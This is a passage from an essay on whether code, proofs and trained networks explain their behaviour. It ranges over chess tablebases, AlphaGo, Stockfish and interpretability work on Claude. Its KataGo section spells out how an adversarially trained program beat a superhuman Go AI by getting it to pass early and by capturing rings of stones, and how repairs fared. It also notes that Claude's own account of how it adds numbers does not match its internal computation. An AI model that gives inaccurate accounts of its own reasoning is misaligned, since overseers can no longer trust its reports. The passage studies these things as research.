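Later tables produced much longer wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* gives the record for six pieces as a mate in 262 moves, which Lewis Stiller published in 1991. For seven pieces, the Lomonosov tables of 2012 revealed a forced mate in 549. Some accounts give 517 or 545, but those figures describe another position. According to *Eight-piece tablebases*, that position takes 545 moves to reach checkmate and 517 to reach conversion, when the win passes into a simpler ending. Chessdom claims that no human could win the 545-move position against a modern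 program without the tables, which is believable after Toronto even without a full-length test.

The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that playing through the 262-move mate was like "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". He said a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does.

In one sense the tables do justify every move. The first move of the 549-move win is right because it leads to a position from which White can force mate in 548, and all the other entries support that claim. The program that generated the tables follows from the rules of chess. But nobody has an explanation that is shorter than the tables and more specific than the rules, such as a plan that a player could remember and apply to the next position.

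Guesses about eight-piece endings show how little the existing tables had taught people about the length of wins. ChessBase reports that some people speculated there would be wins of more than 1,000 moves, because the record had roughly doubled from six pieces to seven. *Eight-piece tablebases* reports that the longest win without pawns is apparently 400 moves. That figure could still rise, since it is based on about 15 per cent of the pawnless endings, chosen as the most likely to contain long wins.

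Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes how an open set of seven-piece tables took five months to compute on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. The results can also settle arguments among grandmasters. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black's only drawing move on move 66 was to put the bishop in the corner at h1. Lichess says that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. It is much easier for a commentator to find the reason for a result when the result is already known.

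Such methods solved checkers in 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team built tables for all those with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until enough lines of play reached the tables to settle the result. The proof doesn't give a player a short reason why the game is a draw. Barina's project has checked nearly five times as many numbers as checkers has positions, but it hasn't settled the Collatz conjecture, because there are infinitely many numbers to check.

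### Michie's human window

Michie thought that programmers could do something about this. The queen-and-rook ending can be programmed in several ways, and van Emden and Vellino compare how much memory and calculation each needs. A program that contains only the rules and searches every continuation takes little memory. A person can easily check that its rules are correct but could never carry out the search. A table that lists a move for each position needs almost no calculation, and a person could look up moves in a printed copy, but the table gives no reasons for them.

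Some programs fall between these and divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Such a program recognises the stage from a few features of the position, then searches only as far as the next goal. A person can both understand the program and carry it out, and Michie called the range of programs with these two qualities the human window. He wanted designers to find out whether a task has such a window and, if so, to build programs that fall within it.

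Van Emden and Vellino also argue that in an idealised market, where customers pay for exactly the memory and speed they need, the cheapest program for this ending would be one of the intermediate ones, so choosing an intelligible program would save money. But they concede that even the cheapest real computers have room for the whole table, so designers no longer have a financial reason to aim for the human window and will do so only if they want to. Success with four pieces also does not show that a human window exists for the 549-move win, and nobody has found one.

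Michie's concern extended beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors who could override the system. The mill presses hot steel through a series of rollers whose speeds have to match, and a stoppage is extremely expensive. The operators couldn't understand the computer's actions. At first they were tempted to step in when it was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they needed to. Michie thought the system lacked a "conceptual interface", a way for people and machines to share knowledge as concepts that people can understand. He returned to the subject in *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (Michie, 1980).

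He and the chess master and computer scientist Danny Kopec made this case to policymakers in a 1983 report for the European Commission, *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. The mismatch in the title can limit what published code explains, because a program may be correct and open to inspection and still use concepts that its human supervisors don't have.

### Whether a complete proof is an explanation

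An obvious reply is that a complete and correct proof shows exactly why its result is true, and that anything more would only entertain the reader.

For short proofs the reply is right. The algebra about 4a + 1 explains why those numbers fall, and the four-row table explains the mate in two. The reply has more trouble with long proofs, and mathematicians got an unusually good test of it in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a 166-page proof, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

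The Lean code compiled, and few mathematicians doubted the result. But James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Mathematicians had hoped to learn more than whether the result was true. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably bring new tools for studying complicated flows.

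Buckmaster also called the paper terribly written. His opinion alone would be weak evidence, because he had been working on the same problem and was in a public dispute with OpenAI. But he was nearly as hard on his own rushed paper, and others who had read OpenAI's agreed with him. Their verdict was also only two weeks old. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could still advance the field after serious rewriting. This suggests that a long proof may contain an explanation, but somebody has to find it and write it down.

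According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper's written proof. Hansen still thought the code contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Someone who worked through all 166 pages might therefore understand an argument that the computer never checked. Creel's climate modellers face a similar gap between the algorithm they describe and the program they run.

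In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's Claude model. Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026) reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. The day after the release, two independent groups announced that the code was correct, but other experts had yet to review it.

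A complete proof can have no defect and still not explain its result, because an explanation has to help human readers understand. Gómez-Serrano complained that the Navier–Stokes paper didn't show which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. Lean can't supply this information, because it checks a routine step and the central idea in the same way, and rejects the proof if either is wrong.

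## Go and chess programs that learn to judge positions

Deep Blue's designers gave each feature in its evaluation function a meaning. Today's strongest chess and Go programs score positions with a trained neural network, so their source code has no line about king safety or the value of a knight.

### Learning from self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a board, and each tries to control more of it than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties comes off the board. Strong players can often see at a glance that a group is in trouble, but programmers never managed to turn this judgement into a good hand-written evaluation function.

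AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned the judgement from examples. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used two kinds of network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and its value network learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used no human games at all. It started with random weights and improved through self-play, in a loop that is easy to write down:

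```
play games against yourself, choosing each move by tree search
adjust the policy weights towards the moves that the search preferred
adjust the value weights towards the actual results of the games
repeat with the new weights
```

The first line relies on Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a search tree one position at a time. (The name comes from older programs that finished each trial game with random moves.) The program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a new one, runs the network there, and uses the result to update the average value of every move along the way. Each such trip is a visit. At every step, the program follows the move with the highest sum:

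average value + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number that followed this particular move, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that look likely but have had few visits. Here is an invented position after 100 visits, counting the first visit to the position itself, with c set to 1:

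| Move | P | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner move | 0.60 | 74 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Side move | 0.30 | 24 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Strange move | 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The policy network gave the strange move a probability of only 1 per cent, but its single visit scored well, so the next visit goes there too. If the averages stay the same, the strange move will receive nearly three-quarters of the first 1,000 visits. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

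### AlphaGo's move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and they generally thought one so far from the edge gave the opponent too much territory. Fan Hui, a professional who had been helping DeepMind, said it was not a human move. AlphaGo won the game.

David Silver, who led the project, later looked up the program's figures and found that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The search overrode the policy network, as in the table, which helps explain how a program that had learned from human games could play something so unlike them. But this doesn't explain why the positions after the shoulder hit scored so well. Each score came from millions of weights, none of which has a meaning anyone can look up.

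Professionals have since found good reasons for the move, mostly its influence on the centre of the board. Those reasons would be just as good if the program had picked the point by accident, and the same is true of a grandmaster's reasons for Deep Blue's bishop move. DeepMind never published AlphaGo's code or weights, so outsiders cannot check Silver's figure. But they would have learned little more from the code than the formula above.

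Learned judgement also had gaps. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move 78 that AlphaGo had not anticipated. AlphaGo then made an error and went on to lose the game, its only loss of the match, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts.

### Stockfish's network

The chess program Stockfish went through the same change, and its code was public throughout. Until 2020 anyone could read its evaluation function, which had separate terms for material, mobility, king safety and so on. In September of that year, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had designed for Japanese chess. The new version won ten times as many pairs of games against the previous one as it lost. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the source code.

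The inputs to the first network were still readable. Each combined the square of a king with the type, colour and square of another piece, such as a white king on g1 and a white knight on f3. The network turned each side's 41,024 inputs into 256 numbers, using about 10.5 million weights, then passed both sides' numbers through three smaller layers to get a score. A knight move changes only two inputs for each side, so the program can update the 256 numbers instead of recalculating them. That made the network fast enough for the same alpha-beta search that Deep Blue used.

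The weights are as public as the code, but the 256 numbers have no names. An engineer who compared two quiet positions in the old Stockfish could list the features on which they differed. With the network, the same comparison produces only a list of numbers. Stockfish can print a value for each piece on the board, which it calculates by removing the piece and scoring the position again. This counterfactual explanation is useful for finding which knight contributes most to the score, but it doesn't explain why the knight is worth that much in that position.

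The training data is part of the explanation. The first network learned to reproduce scores that Stockfish had calculated by searching ahead with its hand-written function, so the network retained some of the old chess knowledge in a form that people could no longer read.

### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. David Wu released it in 2019, and anyone can download its source code, its weights and the games it trained on. According to KataGo's training site, by July 2026 1,413 volunteers had contributed more than 95 million self-play games to the public training run, which had 944 networks. Professionals and amateurs have used the program for years to analyse their games.

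Despite all this scrutiny, KataGo had a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited until Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacking program needed only to run KataGo's network on any position it liked. It had no access to the weights, and the researchers did not read KataGo's code for mistakes. The attacker started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

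The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, a player scores nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left stones in KataGo's area, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too and won on points. In 247 of 250 sample games, KataGo passed with its estimated chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, and lost.

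The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second attacker exploits a much deeper fault. It builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a connected ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

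The original KataGo was already far beyond human strength at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. More search helped, but even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also picked five positions in which it had missed its last chance to win and gave it a billion visits in each. It chose a losing move all five times.

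Amateurs easily beat the attacker, so it had evidently found a particular weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an article by the research institute FAR.AI, describes him as an amateur. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Fifteen games by a co-author would be weak evidence alone, but other players have since used the trick against several programs. One of them was FineArt, so keeping its code secret had not protected it.

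### Why the rings fool it

Wu suggested an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, it might pass running totals from stone to stone. Along a row of four stones with one liberty each, the total at the far end is correctly four. In a ring, the total returns to the first stone and goes round again, so the count becomes eight, then twelve, and the network would judge the group much safer than it is.

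There is decent evidence that the ring itself matters. In many positions, breaking the ring removes the misjudgement even though the small group inside is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's internal numbers differed sharply in a few places at its 26th layer. Later training against the attack changed the numbers in the same places. These findings show roughly where the fault arises, but they don't establish that the network counts liberties in the way Wu described. Wu put his confidence in the general idea at over 70 per cent.

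He also thought that rings of this kind were too rare in self-play for the network to learn to handle them. That seems plausible, because both sides of a self-play game share the same misjudgement, so neither would exploit it.

A reader of KataGo's source code could have seen that its network was convolutional, and a very imaginative reader might have suspected that it would have trouble with groups of stones that form a ring. But the network's method of counting, whatever it is, developed in training and isn't written in the code. Wu had noticed a few years earlier that other Go networks had trouble with such groups, and he too discovered this by giving them positions to judge.

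Publishing KataGo still allowed outsiders to train an attacker without anyone's permission, because they could run their own copies millions of times. Wang and colleagues note that another team had beaten a proprietary copy of AlphaZero by a similar method, which required access to that copy. KataGo's older networks, which the attacker needed as practice opponents, were also available.

### Attempts to repair it

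In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Against a network from May 2023 it lost all 50 games, even though KataGo made only 32 visits per move. But with more training, the attacker began winning again by using a slightly different kind of ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and tried two other repairs. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the result. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Newly trained attackers beat them all, still by capturing rings:

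| Network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking, because some attackers trained for longer than others. More search makes the repaired networks harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own account of the work, puts the attacker's success rate against the December 2023 network at only 27 per cent when KataGo made 65,536 visits. Still, people can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, but the program had not learned to after many thousands of examples.

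The transformer result weakens Wu's explanation, since the problem can't come only from passing information between neighbours. It could still come from the rarity of rings in self-play, because the researchers also trained their transformer through self-play.

They also found an unrelated fault. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently to recapture one. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position on the board, which the rules forbid. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits per move. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo gives the stones away "inexplicably". Wu found that changing the rule about repetition, which the network receives as an input, did not change its outputs in such positions. He could only guess why training had produced this behaviour.

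It's unclear whether KataGo still has the weakness, because the newest network in a published test of this kind appears to be from May 2024, and KataGo's developers have released several stronger ones since. The May 2026 release notes, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training transformers, and a transformer network followed that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. This is encouraging but doesn't show whether the network handles rings correctly, and the earlier transformer is a reason not to assume that it does.

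In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. There is no sign that he used the ring trick. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten a version of the program after giving it a nine-stone head start, which shows how narrow the weakness is and how badly KataGo can lose to someone who knows about it.

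### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Interpretability research studies what a trained model's internal computations represent and do. Some of its clearest successes have been with chess programs, where researchers can check their findings against centuries of human chess knowledge and strong engines.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and co-authors tested whether AlphaZero had developed the concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. They took positions from human games and calculated a number for each concept, such as the balance of material or the safety of a king. Many of the concepts' definitions came from the hand-written evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish. They then recorded AlphaZero's activations, the intermediate numbers inside its network, and fitted a formula that predicted each concept's number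 from a weighted sum of the activations. If the formula also works on new positions, the activations contain information about the concept.

The method worked well for many human concepts. When the researchers applied it to copies of the network from different stages of training, they found that many concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

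This was good evidence that a program can learn human concepts without human teachers. But the activations may contain enough information to calculate king safety even if the network never uses that information to choose a move. The method can also detect only concepts that somebody has already defined, so it could easily miss whatever AlphaZero had learned better than people had.

### Looking ahead without a search

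Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network plays well without a tree search, by choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and co-authors investigated whether the network relies on simple heuristics or works out future moves. They used tactical puzzles that had a single best line and were hard to solve without looking ahead.

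Researchers studying the chess program Leela went beyond McGrath's method by intervening in the network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, then copies the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the information at that square was helping to produce that move. The squares where later moves in the solution would land were unusually important. Disabling certain parts of the network that carried information between moves also made the correct move less probable. With a third test, similar to McGrath's, the researchers could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

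The evidence that the network looks ahead is strong because the first two tests showed that the information affects its output. But the researchers chose puzzles that require looking ahead, and the network may work differently in quiet positions. They did not describe how the network looks ahead. They also examined only one line at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternative lines.

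Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions, which makes it hard to explain every move with a single description of the mechanism.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution seems to emerge partway through the network but does not become its final choice. The study attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. So even a correct account of Leela's look-ahead may not explain the move it plays. In an ordinary game, Leela also runs a tree search that can overrule the network's first choice.

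### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Lisa Schut and co-authors looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't already have. They compared AlphaZero's preferred lines of play with inferior ones to find patterns of activations that distinguished them. They kept patterns that another network could learn from examples and that did not seem to be present in human games. For each pattern, they collected positions in which it was prominent.

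Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final round.

This study goes further than most interpretability studies because people used its findings to solve positions they had not seen before. But only four people took part, and they may have improved partly by getting used to the kind of puzzle or to the moves AlphaZero tends to play. They learned from examples rather than from a stated rule, so the study did not give other players an explanation they could read. The researchers also looked only for concepts that appear as weighted sums of a few activations, and they acknowledge that AlphaZero may store others in more complicated ways.

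Suppose AlphaZero chooses a bishop move over a rook move because it estimates a 54 per cent chance of winning with the bishop move and 53 per cent with the rook move. McGrath's method might reveal that the network's activations reflect king safety in both positions. Schut's might show that the bishop move belongs to a family of similar ideas, which would help a student remember it. A full explanation would also have to include how much each idea contributed to the one-point difference, what else contributed, and how the search combined thousands of such estimates. None of these studies attempts such an explanation for even one move.

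### Putting engine moves into words

Several recent projects use language models to explain engine moves in ordinary sentences. Fluent chess commentary is now easy to produce, so the difficulty is checking whether it is true.

*GameCommBench* (2026), a set of tests for commentary on chess and Go, separates describing a move from analysing it and from supplying historical background. Of the three, only analysis has to address why somebody played the move. A program can describe a chess move perfectly by copying the two squares from the game record.

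*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) compares chess commentary with an engine's evaluation to test whether the commentary treats good moves as good and bad moves as bad. It measures a mistake by the loss in winning chances, because a pawn matters more in some positions than in others. By the formula the chess site Lichess uses, losing a pawn's worth lowers a player's winning chances by about nine percentage points in an even position, but by about two when the player is eight pawns ahead. The test had 325 positions but left out 60 borderline ones, where human experts often disagree with the engine for sensible practical reasons.

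This measure counts a comment on a good move as correct even if it takes no clear view of the move, but a comment on a bad move has to criticise it. That is fair to a commentator who explains a good move without judging it. But a comment that criticises a blunder for entirely the wrong reason would also count as correct.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tests its model, Queen, by having it play. Queen and several other models each played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths. Queen's rating was more than 450 points above Gemini's and more than 600 above Sol's, both of which are general-purpose models. It remained weaker than Leela, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of putting an expert's unspoken knowledge into words. The games are a demanding test of whether the recommended moves are good, but they don't test the reasons given for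 them, and many strong human players are poor at explaining their moves.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) sets a more practical standard. It uses an engine and a language model to pick out the important branches of a strategy and describe them briefly, then measures how well a player can follow the description. This comes close to what Donald Michie wanted from programs. A description that players can follow well could be very useful to a student, but it might still leave out what made the engine choose the strategy.

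*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs about 69,000 Go positions that strong human players had reviewed with KataGo's analysis of them, and uses the analysis to check written explanations. This is sensible for most positions, because KataGo judges them better than the reviewers do. But KataGo made only 2,000 visits per position, and the 2022 version lost 97 per cent of its games to the ring attack even with twice as many visits. If a reviewer warned that a large ring of stones was about to die, a network with that weakness could mark the warning as an error.

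## Language models with published code and weights

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. KataGo and Leela combine a trained network with a tree search whose rules anyone can read. A language model usually has no such search, so even less of its behaviour comes from its code.

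### Two hundred lines of code

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete language model in 200 lines of Python, including the program that trains it. It learns from a list of 32,000 first names and then invents new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Its tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. Once trained, it produces each letter like this:

```
look up a list of 16 numbers for the latest letter and its position
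mix in information from the lists for earlier letters
pass the result through a small network of artificial neurons
calculate a score for each possible next letter
turn the scores into probabilities, draw a letter and repeat
```

The second line, called attention, is the only step that moves information from one place in the text to another. Networks that alternate the second and third lines are called transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models and in the ranking of posts in X's feed. microgpt goes through those two lines once for each letter, while a large model goes through them dozens of times, in successive layers, before it produces a token.

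microgpt has 4,192 weights. Of these, 688 belong to the lookup tables in the first line. Each of the other 3,504 multiplies one number, and the program adds the product to a running total, as the second bank's program did. That makes 7,008 operations per letter, plus a smaller number for attention and some housekeeping. Someone with a calculator who took five seconds over each operation would need about ten hours for one letter.

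Much larger models need only a little more code. Karpathy's earlier *nanoGPT* defines its network in about 300 lines and can load any of the four sets of weights that OpenAI published for its 2019 model GPT-2. Karpathy later wrote a whole chat system, including its training program and web page, in about 8,000 lines, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat*. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a current model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

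| Model | Lines that define the network | Weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200, including training | 4,192 | 7,000 |
| Smallest GPT-2, in nanoGPT | 300 | 124 million | 250 million |
| Largest GPT-2, in nanoGPT | 300 | 1.56 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | a few thousand at most | 27 billion | 54 billion |

The last column is an estimate for the larger models. It counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight, leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, and assumes that a model uses all its weights for every token, which some large models don't. The figure for Qwen's code is rougher, and is based on the usual length of published definitions of such networks. But the contrast doesn't depend on precision, because between microgpt and Qwen the number of weights grows more than six million times, and the code perhaps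 ten or twenty times.

The person with the calculator would need about 8,600 years to compute one of Qwen's tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that a model learns its own strategies during training and that the billions of computations behind every word encode them. It wrote that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

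### Same code, different weights

Before training, microgpt's weights are random and it does no better than guessing among its 27 tokens. After 1,000 training steps, the geometric average of the probability it gives to the correct next letter has risen from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. Training does not change the five lines above. If microgpt were trained on a list of medicines instead of the names, the same lines would produce words resembling the names of medicines.

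nanoGPT provides a stricter comparison. Its instructions describe how to load GPT-2's weights and train them a little further on Shakespeare, which can take only a few minutes. The result writes speeches for characters with names like Theodore and Juliet, who warns somebody that "if thou steal, thou shalt not sell thyself". The network has exactly as many weights as before and performs the same operations in the same order. Anyone who compared the two programs line by line would find no difference between them.

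nanochat is about as long as the seL4 kernel, whose correctness Klein and colleagues proved. A similar proof for nanochat could establish that it multiplies and adds exactly as Karpathy intended. The proof would hold for random weights as well as trained ones, so it couldn't explain anything the model wrote.

The code and weights together may not determine the output, because the last of the five lines draws a token at random. To reproduce a particular reply, a user also needs the exact prompt and a record of the draws.

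### What publishing the weights adds

As with KataGo, anyone who has the weights can test the model without the developer's permission. Unlike Deep Blue, a downloaded model stays available and doesn't change. A researcher can see how the answer changes after altering one word of the prompt, training the model further, or changing a number the model computes partway through a run.

Published weights also let researchers take measurements inside the network and repeat each other's measurements. Google has published the weights of the small model Gemma-2-2B. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) studied the model's internal computations using a public set of about 2.5 million patterns labelled by example and a public website, Neuronpedia. Outsiders cannot do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra because their developers keep the weights private.

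A model's weights don't include a record of the text it was trained on. OpenAI never released WebText, the collection of web pages on which it trained GPT-2, so outsiders have had to work with an imitation called OpenWebText. A little further training on OpenWebText makes GPT-2 noticeably better at predicting it, so the two collections evidently differ. A reader with all of GPT-2's code and weights still can't look up the pages from which it learned a particular phrase.

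### Tracing a computation

It is easy to record every operation an open-weight model performs to produce one token, but nobody could follow the record. Interpretability researchers try to find a much shorter description that still matches what the network does.

Neurons are poor units for such a description because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement model, a copy of the network in which a much larger set of units, called features, replaces the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

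A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The replacement model had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each one raised or lowered the activity of later ones. The loan table similarly listed what each fact contributed to the total. A full graph is far too big to read, so they discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

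Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using the shortcut and the two-step route together.

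The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. A model that had merely memorised the sentence about Dallas would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

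Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the method holds the early layers at their altered values, which guarantees that certain effects inside the network will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on how Claude's answer changes, since that is not guaranteed to agree.

In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found a very similar route, from city to state to capital, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that anyone can inspect. *ADAG* automates the slow part of the analysis by using a program to group the features and a language model to describe each group. This could save a great deal of work, but the language model's descriptions need checking as much as a person's do.

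A medical example is closer to the cases in which people demand explanations. Researchers asked Claude which other symptom to check for in a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Claude's first suggestion was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which would fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as evidence that Claude connected the symptoms through a diagnosis rather than a superficial association, but notes that the graph only approximates the model.

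LIME, the method that gave doctors a short list of reasons, imitates only a program's outputs. The replacement model imitates the original model's internal numbers, and researchers can test the resulting explanation by intervening in the original. A doctor could use an explanation such as "it suspected pre-eclampsia". But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

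### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn, including the carried 1. In that method, you add from the right. Six and nine make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9.

The attribution graph has no step for carrying. Instead it shows two paths that run in parallel:

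| Path | What it combines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

The two paths determine the answer only in combination, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. From 87 to 96, for example, it is 95. The rough path can therefore be a few units off without changing the result. On this account, an estimate below 90 would make the sum ten too low, because 85 would be nearer than 95. The carried 1 needs no separate step because the rough total already includes it.

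The researchers identified the features by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for 6 and 9 responded whenever one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

The same feature also appeared in texts with no plus sign. One was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and Claude used the feature to predict that volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is a strong check on the feature's label, because the list is very different from the sums the researchers had used to choose that label.

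The schoolbook description correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe how Claude arrived at 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from the many people in its training data who describe how to carry the 1. A different part of the same training shaped the features that do the adding, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

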